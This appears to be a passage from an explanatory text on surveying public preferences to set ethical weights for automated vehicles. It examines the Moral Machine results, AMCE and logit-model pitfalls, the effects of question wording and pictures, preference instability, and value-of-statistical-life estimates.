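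People's strongest preference was for sparing humans over pets, followed by sparing more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Their next strongest preference was for sparing people who crossed legally over those who did not, followed by sparing people of higher status, fit people and women. They only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers, and their preference for letting the car stay on course was weaker still.

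The probability that a visitor spared young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing old ones. If every dilemma about age set young people against old people, visitors spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%. The standard error is 0.0008, so chance has almost no effect on the 0.49 difference.

About 493,000 of the volunteers also filled in a questionnaire on their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. These characteristics made little difference to their preferences, and no group the researchers compared leaned the opposite way from the rest. Reweighting the answers by these characteristics would probably change little. But people who enjoy a game about fatal crashes may differ from others in ways the questionnaire did not cover. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies want. They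 describe the sample as arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to use driverless cars first, but many of the people those cars might hit are not in that group.

The researchers also compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents. They calculated the nine preferences for each country and used a program that groups countries with similar results. Three clusters emerged:

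- a Western cluster, with North America and many European countries
- an Eastern cluster, with countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some countries with French influence

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also strongly preferred to spare women and fit people, and had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The clusters hardly differed in how much they favoured pedestrians over passengers, or people who crossed legally over those who did not.

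Some of the differences between countries fit what is known about those countries. People in poorer countries and countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. In countries with more economic inequality, people treated characters of high and low status more differently. Awad and colleagues take these patterns as a sign that the data are reliable despite the volunteer sample. The patterns make it unlikely that the answers are noise, but the people who visit such a website may be a more unusual group in a poor country than in a rich one, which could create or hide differences between countries.

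The figures for small countries are also rough. A country with 101 respondents who each completed one session would give about 200 answers about age. A difference in probability of 0.49 would then have a margin of error of about 0.12.

### What an average marginal component effect measures

The 0.49 for age is an average marginal component effect, or AMCE. This is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one feature changes and the others vary at random. Imai (2020), in *Discussion*, gives the formula for options with three features, A, B and C:

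AMCE = average of { Y(1BC against A′B′C′) − Y(0BC against A′B′C′) }

Here 1BC is an option that has feature A, and 0BC is the same option without it. A′B′C′ is the other option in the pair. Y is 1 if the respondent chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. The average covers all respondents and all random combinations of the other features.

An AMCE is useful for comparing the influence of different features within one survey, but it doesn't measure how many lives of one kind people would give up to save one of another. Imagine two towns where everybody would spare one young person rather than one old person, whatever else was true of them. People in the first town might let up to two old people die to save one young person, and people in the second might let up to ten die. The planner would need a weight of 2 in the first town and 10 in the second, but a survey that always sets one young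 person against one old person would give both towns the same AMCE, the largest possible.

A positive AMCE also doesn't mean that most people prefer the feature. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) showed that the majority can prefer the opposite. Conjoint experiments are surveys in which several features of the options vary at once. Imai reproduces the paper's example, in which five voters rank political candidates by sex and party. The same reversal can happen when people choose between road users.

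Suppose each option spares one pedestrian, who is young or old and crossing legally or illegally. Sixty per cent of respondents care first about the law and favour the old only to break ties. The other 40% always spare the young and use the law to break ties.

| Order in which people would spare the pedestrian | 60% of respondents | 40% of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| First | old, legal | young, legal |
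| Second | young, legal | young, illegal |
| Third | old, illegal | old, legal |
| Last | young, illegal | old, illegal |

Age matters to the larger group only when both pedestrians cross legally or both cross illegally, which happens in half of all pairs if each feature is equally likely to take either level. In these pairs, making a pedestrian young instead of old lowers his chance of survival by 0.5. If the other pedestrian is old, the chance falls from 0.5 (a coin toss between two identical people) to 0, and if the other is young, it falls from 1 to 0.5. The average change over all pairs is therefore −0.25.

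For the smaller group, age matters in every pair, and being young raises the chance of survival by 0.5 on average. The AMCE of being young is therefore:

0.6 × (−0.25) + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.05

Sixty percent of respondents would spare the older of two pedestrians who differed only in age, but this survey would probably be reported as showing that people prefer to spare the young. The minority who favor the young have more influence on the result because they rank age above the other feature, while the majority rank it below.

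The result also depends on how often the researchers show each combination. If only 10% of the pedestrians in the survey cross illegally, the two people in a pair have the same legal status 82% of the time, so the larger group's preference for the old matters more often. The AMCE then becomes 0.6 × (−0.41) + 0.4 × 0.5, or about −0.05, so its sign changes even though nobody's preferences have. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, point out that most experiments give every combination equal weight, however rare it is in reality. For a survey about cars, it would make more sense to use the mix of situations that cars meet on the road.

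Defenders of the AMCE say it measures something different. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections* presents it as a feature's effect on a candidate's expected vote share, which holds however much voters differ and however strong their preferences are. A later version, *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (2022), relates it to the Borda rule, a voting method in which each voter gives an option more points the higher they rank it.

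This is a good defence for elections, where a party wants to know how many votes a candidate will gain or lose. A regulator might also want a measure that gives more influence to preferences that override other considerations. But that is a choice about how to combine people's views, and the regulator should not present the result as what most people want. The measure would also not give the regulator an exchange rate.

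### From choices to weights

To get weights from choices, researchers usually fit a statistical model. The commonest is the multinomial logit model. Each option gets a score, which is the sum of the coefficients for its features. When there are two options, the probability that a person chooses A is:

P(A) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Each option beyond the second adds a term to the denominator. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. With just two options, A and B, equal scores give each a probability of 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, its probability is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The model never predicts a choice with certainty, because people make mistakes and care about things the survey leaves out.

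A computer then searches for the coefficients that make the observed choices as probable as possible. In the simplest case, all the questions are alike and the options differ in a single feature. If 73 out of 100 people choose the option without that feature, the feature's coefficient is about −1. With several features, the computer looks for the set of coefficients that best fits the answers to all the questions together.

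To find w, a survey could vary the number of cyclists and the number of car occupants who die. If each cyclist's death lowered an option's score by 1.2 and each occupant's death lowered it by 0.8, w would be 1.2/0.8, or 1.5. These coefficients have no fixed unit. When people answer more carelessly, their choices become harder to predict and all the coefficients shrink towards zero, but the ratios between them should stay roughly the same.

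Comparing coefficients from two separate models is therefore risky. Gros and colleagues fitted one model to the critical questions and another to the rest. The coefficient for harming someone with no responsibility for the danger was −1.90 for the critical questions and −0.72 for the rest, and they conclude that responsibility matters more when lives are at stake. That may be true, but the difference could also arise because people answered the critical questions more consistently.

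### How good are the fitted weights?

The researchers tested simplified versions of their models by dividing the data into five parts, fitting the models to four of them and predicting the fifth, and repeating this until they had predicted every part. They left out the 3.4% of answers in which people made no choice. On average, the models predicted 63.8% of the remaining choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 66.6% across the five parts.

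A good model can still have low accuracy when people disagree. If 65% of people chose the first option in every question, the best single prediction for everyone would be right only 65% of the time. The participants did disagree a lot. They scored 0.29 on a common measure of agreement, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. A model that let the weights vary from person to person would predict individuals better, but somebody would still have to combine their weights into one set for the car.

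The sample is also a weak basis for calling the result a society's preferences. Of the 89 participants, 78% were students and 80% were aged 18 to 24. Only 8% travelled mainly by private car, while 36% mainly cycled. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and would keep revising the weights once the cars were in use.

*Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* has a table of the coefficients for critical questions, which are those about physical harm, age and legality. A lower coefficient means people were less willing to choose an action with that feature.

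| Feature | Level | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | severe injury | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| | death | −0.70 | 0.08 |
| Victim's age | 80 or over | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| | 50–70 | −0.33 | 0.20 |
| | 20–49 | −1.77 | 0.63 |
| | child | −1.30 | 0.66 |
| Legality of the car's action | fully legal | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| | minor infraction | −1.71 | 0.38 |
| | moderate infraction | −1.24 | 0.32 |
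| | severe violation | −1.87 | 0.26 |

Some of these weights lead to choices that few participants can have meant. They imply that the car should injure a child rather than a 30-year-old, and commit a moderate infraction rather than a minor one. The survey's example of a minor infraction was briefly entering a bus lane to avoid an obstacle, and its example of a moderate one was speeding by 10 to 20 km/h in a residential area to get around it. The coefficients for the two ages differ by less than either of their standard errors, so chance may explain the first result. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the second, because the coefficients for the two infractions differ by more than either standard error.

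The zeros are also puzzling. The researchers say the first level of each feature is a baseline with a value of 0, but a baseline fixed at zero normally has no standard error. For physical harm, the table has no baseline at all. It is therefore safest to look only at differences between levels of the same feature.

### A death or an injury

Suppose a car has to choose between killing someone over 80 and severely injuring someone aged 20 to 49, and everything else is equal. The scores, with physical harm to three decimal places as in the researchers' text, are:

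- death of the older person: −0.697 + 0 = −0.697
- severe injury of the younger person: 0.455 − 1.77 = −1.315

The death scores 0.618 higher. The researchers do not report this case, but the model's formula predicts that 1 / (1 + e^(−0.618)), or about 65%, of people would choose the death.

The calculation might reflect what the participants thought. When the researchers asked how they had made their decisions, some mentioned preferring the death of a person over 80 to a lifetime of post-traumatic stress for a child. But in the same survey, all the participants said that a car should always take physical harm into account, while only 10% said it should always take the victim's age into account. There are several reasons to doubt that the calculation reflects their views.

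The coefficient of −1.77 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3.0 to −0.5. Across that range, with the other coefficients held fixed, the predicted share who would choose the death runs from 35% to 86%. The 12 critical questions also provide only 12 comparisons between one action and another, but the six features have 14 separate differences between levels to estimate. The comparisons cannot determine all 14 without the rare "no choice" answers. The researchers found 13 pairs of coefficients in this model so closely correlated that it was hard to separate their effects. They merged or dropped some of these coefficients before testing the predictions, so the 63.8% does not measure the accuracy of the weights in the table.

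Another problem, which more data would not fix, is that the model adds the features together. It subtracts 1.77 when the victim is aged 20 to 49, whether that person dies or is injured. But the usual reason for favouring younger people is that they have more years to lose, and someone who survives an injury keeps most of those years. In the cost function described earlier, the weight multiplies the severity instead. If a severe injury were a quarter as bad as a death, the car would kill the older person to spare the younger one a severe injury only if the younger person's weight were more than four times the older person's. Researchers can make a logit model behave more like this by including interactions, which let the effect of age depend on the severity of the harm. Gros and colleagues did not test any interactions, but they suggest doing so in future work.

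Putting the scores straight into a planner would cause further problems. The goal function always picks the action with the higher score, so a car would choose the death every time, even though the model predicts that 35% of people would object. A planner also has to multiply harm by its probability, which makes no sense with these scores. The critical questions never included an uninjured person, so zero on this scale does not mean "no harm". The coefficient for a severe injury is positive, so on that feature alone, a path would look better the more likely it was to injure someone severely.

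Before anyone uses the fitted weights, researchers should calculate what the weights imply in cases where the answer seems obvious, such as whether a worse injury or a more serious offence always counts as worse. If an implication looks strange, they can put that exact choice to a new group of people. Suppose the model predicts that 65% would choose to let the older person die. If far fewer did, the model would be wrong. If about 65% did, the regulator would have a harder decision to make.

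## Testing whether the survey measured what people want

If a second group of respondents gives the same surprising answer as the first, the answer is probably not due to chance, but the question itself may still have produced it. Researchers can check this by changing something that should not affect a person with a settled view, such as the wording, the pictures or the day they ask. They can also change something that should matter, such as the probability of a death, and see whether the answers change by the right amount.

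### An option to treat people alike

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose who would die, so anyone who thought a car should ignore age had no direct way to say so. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this matters. In their first study, 2,352 Americans and Britons were randomly assigned to answer one of two versions of a questionnaire. One version offered two answers, for example that self-driving cars should kill elderly people and save children, or the reverse. The other added a third answer, that cars should treat the lives of both groups equally.

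In a second study, with 843 Americans, they reworded the third answer to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The table compares the two studies. Its figures on age and number come from *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024), which takes them from the supplementary tables.

| Possible victims | Forced choice, first study | Chose equal treatment, first study | Chose equal treatment, second study |
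|---|---|---|---|
| Men or women | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More people or fewer | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

In the second study, 88.8% also wanted cars to ignore fitness and 84.7% wanted them to ignore social status. But 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who obey the law over people who break it. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road, and 89.9% chose the car that considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, over the one that also considered personal characteristics.

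The forced answers were still informative. If everyone who wanted equal treatment had tossed a coin when forced to choose, about 61% of people would have saved the children (the 22.2% who wanted that anyway, plus half of 77.3%), but 96.1% did. Most people who want a car to treat the young and old alike must therefore lean towards the child when forced to choose. The same is true of sex, where coin tosses would have given a result close to 50%.

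People may be willing to use age or sex to break a tie without wanting either written into software. Bigman and Gray point out that if the Moral Machine had forced visitors to choose between black and white people, which it did not, the totals might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. People who choose equal treatment want a weight of 1 in the cost function, but a forced choice between one child and one elderly person would count most of them as wanting a higher weight for the child.

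### The reply from the Moral Machine's researchers

In their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object to the wording of the third answer. Only the first two answers mention killing, which makes the third more attractive. They point out that one could describe the same policy by saying that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The second study used less flattering wording, and the share choosing equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Some of that fall may be because the second study recruited through a different website and had no British participants. A majority still wanted cars to ignore age.

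They also argue that visitors to the Moral Machine could have ignored age. Every dilemma varied at least two features, so a visitor could decide based on the others, and if millions had done so, age would have come last in the ranking. That is true, but the results from Bigman and Gray's forced-choice group show that few people answer this way, even though most would choose equal treatment if it were an option.

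Their best evidence comes from a previously unpublished part of the website. After making 13 decisions, visitors could agree to answer more questions, and those who did saw nine sliders, one for each preference. The slider for age had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the middle meant treating them equally. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the strong preferences for humans, larger numbers, the young and pedestrians who crossed legally remained. For sex, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and staying on course, the most common position was the middle.

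Social status was the exception. People favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equality on the sliders. Awad and colleagues accept that people would probably be unhappy if cars acted on the bias in the dilemma choices.

Each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the 13 decisions. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people may have been reluctant to contradict the choices they had just made. More than 99% of those who saw the page moved at least one slider, so they did not just accept the estimates. But someone whose slider starts far from the middle may move it towards the middle and stop too early. Starting the sliders at random positions would have shown how much the starting point affected the answers.

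The two sides disagree less than their papers suggest. Both methods indicate that people want the car to treat everyone alike regardless of sex, fitness or status, and that most people want it to save more lives. The main disagreement is about age. The slider responses favour the young, but a majority of Bigman and Gray's participants choose equality. On this evidence, a regulator could leave sex, fitness and status out of the cost function, but would need a better survey to find out what the public thinks about age.

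### What people mean by "equally"

In Bigman and Gray's first study, 39.7% of participants wanted cars to treat larger and smaller groups equally, although only 0.3% wanted to save the smaller group. Some of them may have meant that every life counts the same, in which case a car would save the larger group. Others may have meant that each group should have the same chance, in which case it would kill the larger group half the time. We can't tell from the answers which they meant.

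Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that people mostly want impartiality, which the paper defines as personal characteristics having no influence on the decision. That definition leaves open how the car should choose. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. Picking at random and always staying on course are both impartial, but picking at random gives the two people equal chances of surviving, while staying on course kills the woman because she is in the way.

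The researchers asked 102 people about three pairs of possible victims: a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. For each pair, participants could save one, save the other or choose an impartial rule. The question appeared three times, with a different rule each time. Participants chose the impartial rule 76% of the time when it was inaction, 67% when it was random choice and 61% when it was for the car to alternate between the two kinds of victim.

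Participants' answers depended more on the kind of victim than on the rule. Across the three rules, they chose impartiality 90% of the time for the man and the woman, 74% for the doctor and the homeless person, and only 41% for the child and the elderly person. The rest of the answers on age favoured the child. The sample is small, and everyone answered all nine questions, so participants could compare the rules, which most survey respondents cannot do. But the low figure for age suggests that some people find the word "equally" more appealing than any of the policies it could describe.

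The distinction also affects how to read an experiment by De Freitas and Cikara. Participants were less outraged by cars that chose their victims at random than by cars that deliberately killed members of one group. De Freitas and Cikara took this as support for random choice. Paulo and colleagues think participants liked the impartiality of random choice and would also accept other impartial rules.

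Asking about risk makes the word even more ambiguous. Suppose one path gives a cyclist 4 units of risk and the car's occupant none, while another gives each 2.5 units. A planner that weights both people's risk equally takes the first path, because the total is 4 instead of 5. Someone who wants people to share the danger equally would take the second. Support for inaction is also hard to interpret. When there is one possible victim on each side, staying on course causes no extra deaths, so we can't tell from the answers whether people would want the car to stay on course when swerving would halve the risk.

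### Drawings, animations and icons

Pictures can influence answers as much as words do. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed the same traffic scenes to two groups, mostly students. One group of 103 people saw black-and-white drawings, and the other, of 101, saw 3D animations. Both groups also read a short description of each scene, then rated from 1 to 5 how relevant various considerations were to the car's decision.

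The largest difference was in the ratings for damage to the car. In scenes where people were in little or no danger, it was rated 3.81 on average with drawings and 3.11 with animations. Physical harm to people was rated higher with animations (3.77) than with drawings (3.58). In scenes where harm was likely, a pedestrian's own responsibility for the danger was rated 3.12 with drawings and 3.55 with animations.

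The researchers conclude that animations make people more concerned with minimising harm. The ratings for damage and physical harm fit that explanation, but the animations group also gave higher ratings to the pedestrian's responsibility and to social status, which have little to do with minimising harm. That group may have given higher ratings in general. The two groups took part about a year apart and weren't randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the start. Even if the animations caused the difference, the experiment can't show whether it came from movement, colour, depth or background detail.

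More vivid pictures don't necessarily make a survey better at measuring how people weigh lives. The researchers avoided virtual reality because they wanted participants to judge as observers, and it would have made them drivers or pedestrians. People who see the scene from the driver's seat may answer as drivers even when asked to answer as citizens.

People can also misread a simple picture. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, discuss a Moral Machine character marked with a medical symbol. When one of them asked relatives to try the website, some took the character for a doctor and others for a patient, which led them to make different choices. This was an informal test with a few relatives, but survey designers can easily find this kind of fault in advance by asking a handful of people to describe what they see.

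Furey and Hill also criticise the Moral Machine for not controlling the order of its dilemmas, citing psychological studies in which people judged trolley cases differently depending on which case they saw first. This is less serious than it sounds, because the website picked dilemmas at random for each visitor, so no single order could push everyone's answers the same way. That could happen in a short survey that asks everyone the same questions in the same order.

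### Small risks and ordinary traffic

Even when everybody understands the pictures and the words, a weight taken from certain deaths may not hold for small risks.

Gros and colleagues asked about scenes with a high probability of harm and scenes with a low one, or none. The dangerous scenes included emergencies such as failed brakes in front of a crossing. In one of the others, an empty car drives down a narrow one-way street with a pedestrian on each pavement, one of them in a wheelchair, and has to decide where in the road to drive and whether to slow down. These are some of the average ratings from the group that saw drawings:

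| Consideration | Harm likely | Harm unlikely or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm to people | 4.54 | 3.58 |
| Everyone's claim to a certain number of years of life | 3.11 | 2.63 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.46 | 3.08 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.81 |

The ratings changed a lot, but this doesn't show that the weights changed. Ratings of relevance depend on probability and severity as well as weight, so a person whose weights never change would still rate physical harm as less relevant when it is unlikely. The ratings still show that a survey of only fatal emergencies would miss much of what people care about in ordinary driving.

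A better test would ask the same person about the same trade-off twice, once in terms of deaths and once in terms of small risks. Suppose she thinks the deaths of two cyclists are as bad as the deaths of three car occupants, which gives a cyclist's death a weight of 1.5. She should be indifferent between adding a risk of two in a billion to a cyclist and adding a risk of three in a billion to an occupant. If she protects the cyclist every time, or says that such tiny risks don't matter, the weight from the first question does not describe her view of the second.

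A regulator should not assume that a weight carries over from certain deaths to small risks. Goodall's example of the trapped miners gives one reason to expect that it won't always do so. Another is that many people prefer inaction, and those who want a car to stay in its lane by default may not accept a swerve that lowers the total risk only slightly.

On the other hand, a rule for every car in a country turns tiny risks into a fairly predictable number of deaths. If a lane position would kill about 20 more cyclists a year and save about 30 car occupants, it makes sense to ask people about those totals, which are also easier to understand than a risk of one in a billion. Researchers could ask about both the yearly totals and the risk on a single journey. If the answers agree, the regulator can be more confident in the weight, and if they don't, it has to decide which answer should count.

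Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević, whose work Gros and colleagues cite, would drop the fatal emergencies altogether. They argue for replacing abstract trolley dilemmas with realistic traffic simulations, because these are closer to the way people make moral decisions when driving. The choices a planner makes all day are much more like the one on the street with the wheelchair user than the one at a crossing with failed brakes.

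But people may overestimate the probability of harm in an ordinary scene. When Gros and colleagues asked whether the probability of harm was high, participants who saw drawings correctly said no in 60% of the scenes where it was low, and those who saw animations did so in only 50%. A weight fitted to their answers would be wrong, because the researchers would be multiplying by a small probability while the participants were imagining a large one. It would help to state the probability in the question and to ask participants afterwards how likely they thought the harm was.

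### Asking the same question again

Surveys normally include each question only once, so they can't show whether people would give the same answer next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this with choices between kidney patients. They asked participants to complete ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the patients' features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

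One of the repeated pairs in the second of their two studies was:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 10 | 30 |
| Body weight | normal | overweight |

About 63% of the answers favoured patient A. On average, participants chose the patient they usually favoured 86% of the time, so they went against their own usual choice in about one answer in seven. The other two contested pairs in this study gave similar results. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, people stuck to their choice at least 99% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any of the six pairs.

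Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the reversals. Participants in the second study had to confirm every choice, and they changed their answer in under 2% of cases. They also took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the reversals either, because one of the pairs that nearly everyone agreed on also differed in all five features. Reversals were more common when a participant's estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that these were close calls.

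Both samples were small. The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers. These people may be more careful than most, in which case the general public would be less consistent. People also change their answers to dilemmas that don't involve kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues report that between 8% and 20% of participants in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study of trolley-type dilemmas changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

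Random reversals do limited damage to estimates of a society's average weights, although they would make people seem more divided than they are. Suppose 70% of people usually prefer A and everyone goes against their usual choice 14% of the time. A single survey would then find 0.7 × 86% + 0.3 × 14%, or about 64%, in favour of A, which is a smaller majority than the true 70%.

They distort estimates of one person's weights more. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of a participant's sessions in the second study and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. With a simple model, predictions from two sessions by the same person agreed on 83% of pairs on average, compared with 78% for two different people. Some of the disagreement came from having only about 60 answers per session, because even a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule without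 error scored only 89%. But if a survey gives each person a single session, the differences it finds between people may partly reflect changes in each person's answers from day to day.

### Asking people for their reasons

Models of this kind usually assume that each feature adds a fixed amount to a patient's score. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about how they would allocate kidneys and found that many reasoned differently. Ten used thresholds or other rules in which equal increases in a feature did not count equally. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, and many ignored small differences even in features they thought mattered.

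Waiting time is a good example. After the interviewers said that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, several participants decided that waiting time mattered only once it came near that range. Suppose one of them starts counting waiting time at 5 years. She sees no difference between patients who have waited 1 year and 4 years, but a large one between patients who have waited 4 years and 6. A model that adds a fixed amount per year treats the first difference as larger, because it is 3 years and the second is only 2.

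People can also use the same feature for different reasons. Some participants wanted to consider a patient's past drinking or smoking because it might predict how well the patient would look after a new kidney, while others held the patient responsible for their illness. If the patient has recovered from an addiction, the first group should no longer count it against them, but the second group may still do so. A choice survey that mentions only past drinking would produce the same coefficient for both groups.

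People's reasons matter even if, as a defender of simple models could argue, the machine only needs to make the choices people would make. Models can predict choices well, as those of Boerstler and colleagues did. Their more flexible models, which can represent thresholds, predicted 89% of participants' answers on average in the second study. Researchers can also build thresholds into a simpler model once they know about them. But good predictions within a survey are weak evidence about cases outside it, where reasons matter most. A model might fit answers about cyclists who ride without lights, then give the wrong answer for a cyclist whose light has just failed.

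Twenty interviewees are too few to estimate how common each way of reasoning is, and people do not always know why they made a choice. Still, Keswani and colleagues found that six participants were unsure of their judgements and four changed opinions they had expressed earlier in the conversation. A choice survey would have recorded these judgements as ordinary answers. This fits a suggestion in the reply by Awad and colleagues that different methods may get different results because people's preferences on these questions have not yet settled. If so, a survey partly records views that people form while answering it.

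### Checks to demand before accepting a survey

Whoever commissions a survey can ask for the following checks before it begins. Most are cheap because the researchers only need to give a random part of the sample a different version of the questions.

- **Offer equal treatment to half the respondents.** When Bigman and Gray did this, the share who wanted cars to save children over elderly people fell from 96% to 22%.
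- **Spell out what equal treatment would make the car do.** In the study by Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, support for impartiality ranged from 61% to 76% depending on the rule.
- **Try at least two wordings, and mention death in every option or in none.** Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 points on half of Bigman and Gray's questions when the third answer mentioned killing.
- **Start sliders at random positions.** The Moral Machine's sliders started from people's earlier choices, so nobody can tell how far those choices held the answers in place.
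- **Test the pictures, and vary the order of the questions.** Furey and Hill's relatives disagreed about whether a character was a doctor or a patient. If the survey compares drawings with animations, the researchers should assign people to them at random and in the same period, which Gros and colleagues did not do.
- **Repeat the main trade-offs with small, stated risks.** Relevance ratings changed sharply between dangerous and ordinary scenes, and only a question with stated probabilities can show whether the weights changed too.
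- **Ask how likely people thought the harm was.** Half the answers from people who saw animations failed to recognise a low-risk scene as low-risk.
- **Put some questions to the same people again a week later.** On contested pairs of patients in their second study, Boerstler and colleagues' participants went against their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time.
- **Interview some of the respondents, and test the model for thresholds.** Half of the people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed used rules that a model with fixed amounts per unit cannot represent.
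- **Report the results with and without the people who failed attention checks.** Bigman and Gray excluded 647 of the 2,999 people in their first study, which is enough to change a close result.

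## Inferring values from what people pay and how they drive

A survey respondent gives up nothing by saying that cyclists should count for more than car occupants. The same person may decide every day whether to wear a seat belt or wait behind a cyclist, and those decisions involve giving up time, money or safety. Researchers can infer preferences from such decisions, and economists have done this the longest, mainly using choices about money.

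### What people pay for safety

People buy a lower chance of death only as part of other purchases. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and one fewer of them should die, so their value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. The life is "statistical" because nobody can tell in advance whose life will be saved. As Goodall points out, paying this sum doesn't entitle anyone to kill somebody.

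Most estimates come from wages, because workers usually want extra pay for extra danger. Researchers can't simply compare dangerous jobs with safe ones, since the safest jobs tend to be the best paid. They require more education, and people with higher incomes want more safety. Aldy and Viscusi, in *Age Differences in the Value of Statistical Life*, describe how economists get around this with an equation that compares workers who are otherwise alike. In simplified form, it is:

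ln(wage) = constant + effects of the worker's and the job's other characteristics + γ × yearly risk of death at work

γ is roughly the proportional rise in pay for each unit of risk. If γ is 200, an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 raises pay by about 2%. For someone who earns $60,000 a year, that is $1,200, which implies a VSL of $12 million.

Researchers can also estimate a VSL from people's purchases and habits. Wearing a seat belt has no price, so they have to assign a dollar value to the time and discomfort. Suppose a belt lowers a driver's yearly risk of death by 1 in 20,000, and the researchers value the nuisance at $300 a year. A driver who wears the belt has a VSL of at least $6 million, and one who doesn't has a VSL below that. If the researchers valued the nuisance at $600, the dividing line would be $12 million. *A Tale of the Tails* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2024) reports seat-belt estimates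 from $3.8 million to $17.2 million, depending on such assumptions. The estimate from motorcyclists' helmet use was only $2.9 million.

A low figure may not mean that people care little about their lives. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, argue that drivers leave their belts off because the danger on any one trip seems too small to worry about. If each trip carries a 1 in 4 million risk of death, 40,000 trips over a lifetime add up to a risk of about 1 in 100. Someone might ignore the risk of a single trip but take the lifetime risk seriously, and an economist who looked only at single trips would underestimate how much that person values safety.

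The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, gives a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department has since raised it for inflation and real income growth.

A planner could use a VSL to trade safety against time. Goodall quotes the department's 2015 values of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. At those values, ten seconds of a passenger's time is worth about 3.7 cents, the same as avoiding a 4 in a billion risk of death. A car with one passenger should therefore wait ten seconds behind a cyclist if overtaking at once would add more than 4 in a billion to the total risk of death. With two passengers, the threshold doubles. The calculation uses the same value for every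 life, so it leaves open whether harm to the cyclist should count for more than harm to the passenger.

### Does accepting a risk mean approving of it?

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using accident statistics to find out how much risk a society accepts. He argued that society arrives at acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction. If so, the risks people live with today show which risks they find acceptable.

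Starr compared deaths with benefits for several activities and drew three tentative conclusions. The public accepts roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones with the same benefit. The acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit can be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable. People judge other risks against the risk of death from disease. Starr observed that the risk of an activity nearly everyone took part in had settled just below that level, and thought this probably showed "a true societal judgement".

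The first conclusion would matter a great deal for automated vehicles, because a passenger, unlike a pedestrian, chooses to take on the car's risk. If an engineer used Starr's ratio as a weight, the car would expose its passenger to as much as 1,000 units of risk to spare a pedestrian one unit.

Starr's numbers are too fragile to rely on. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to his data. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8, instead of the third power that Starr had found. For involuntary activities, it rose with about the sixth power, but only three data points had a measured benefit. The two new curves crossed, so there was no constant ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk, whether 1,000 or any other value.

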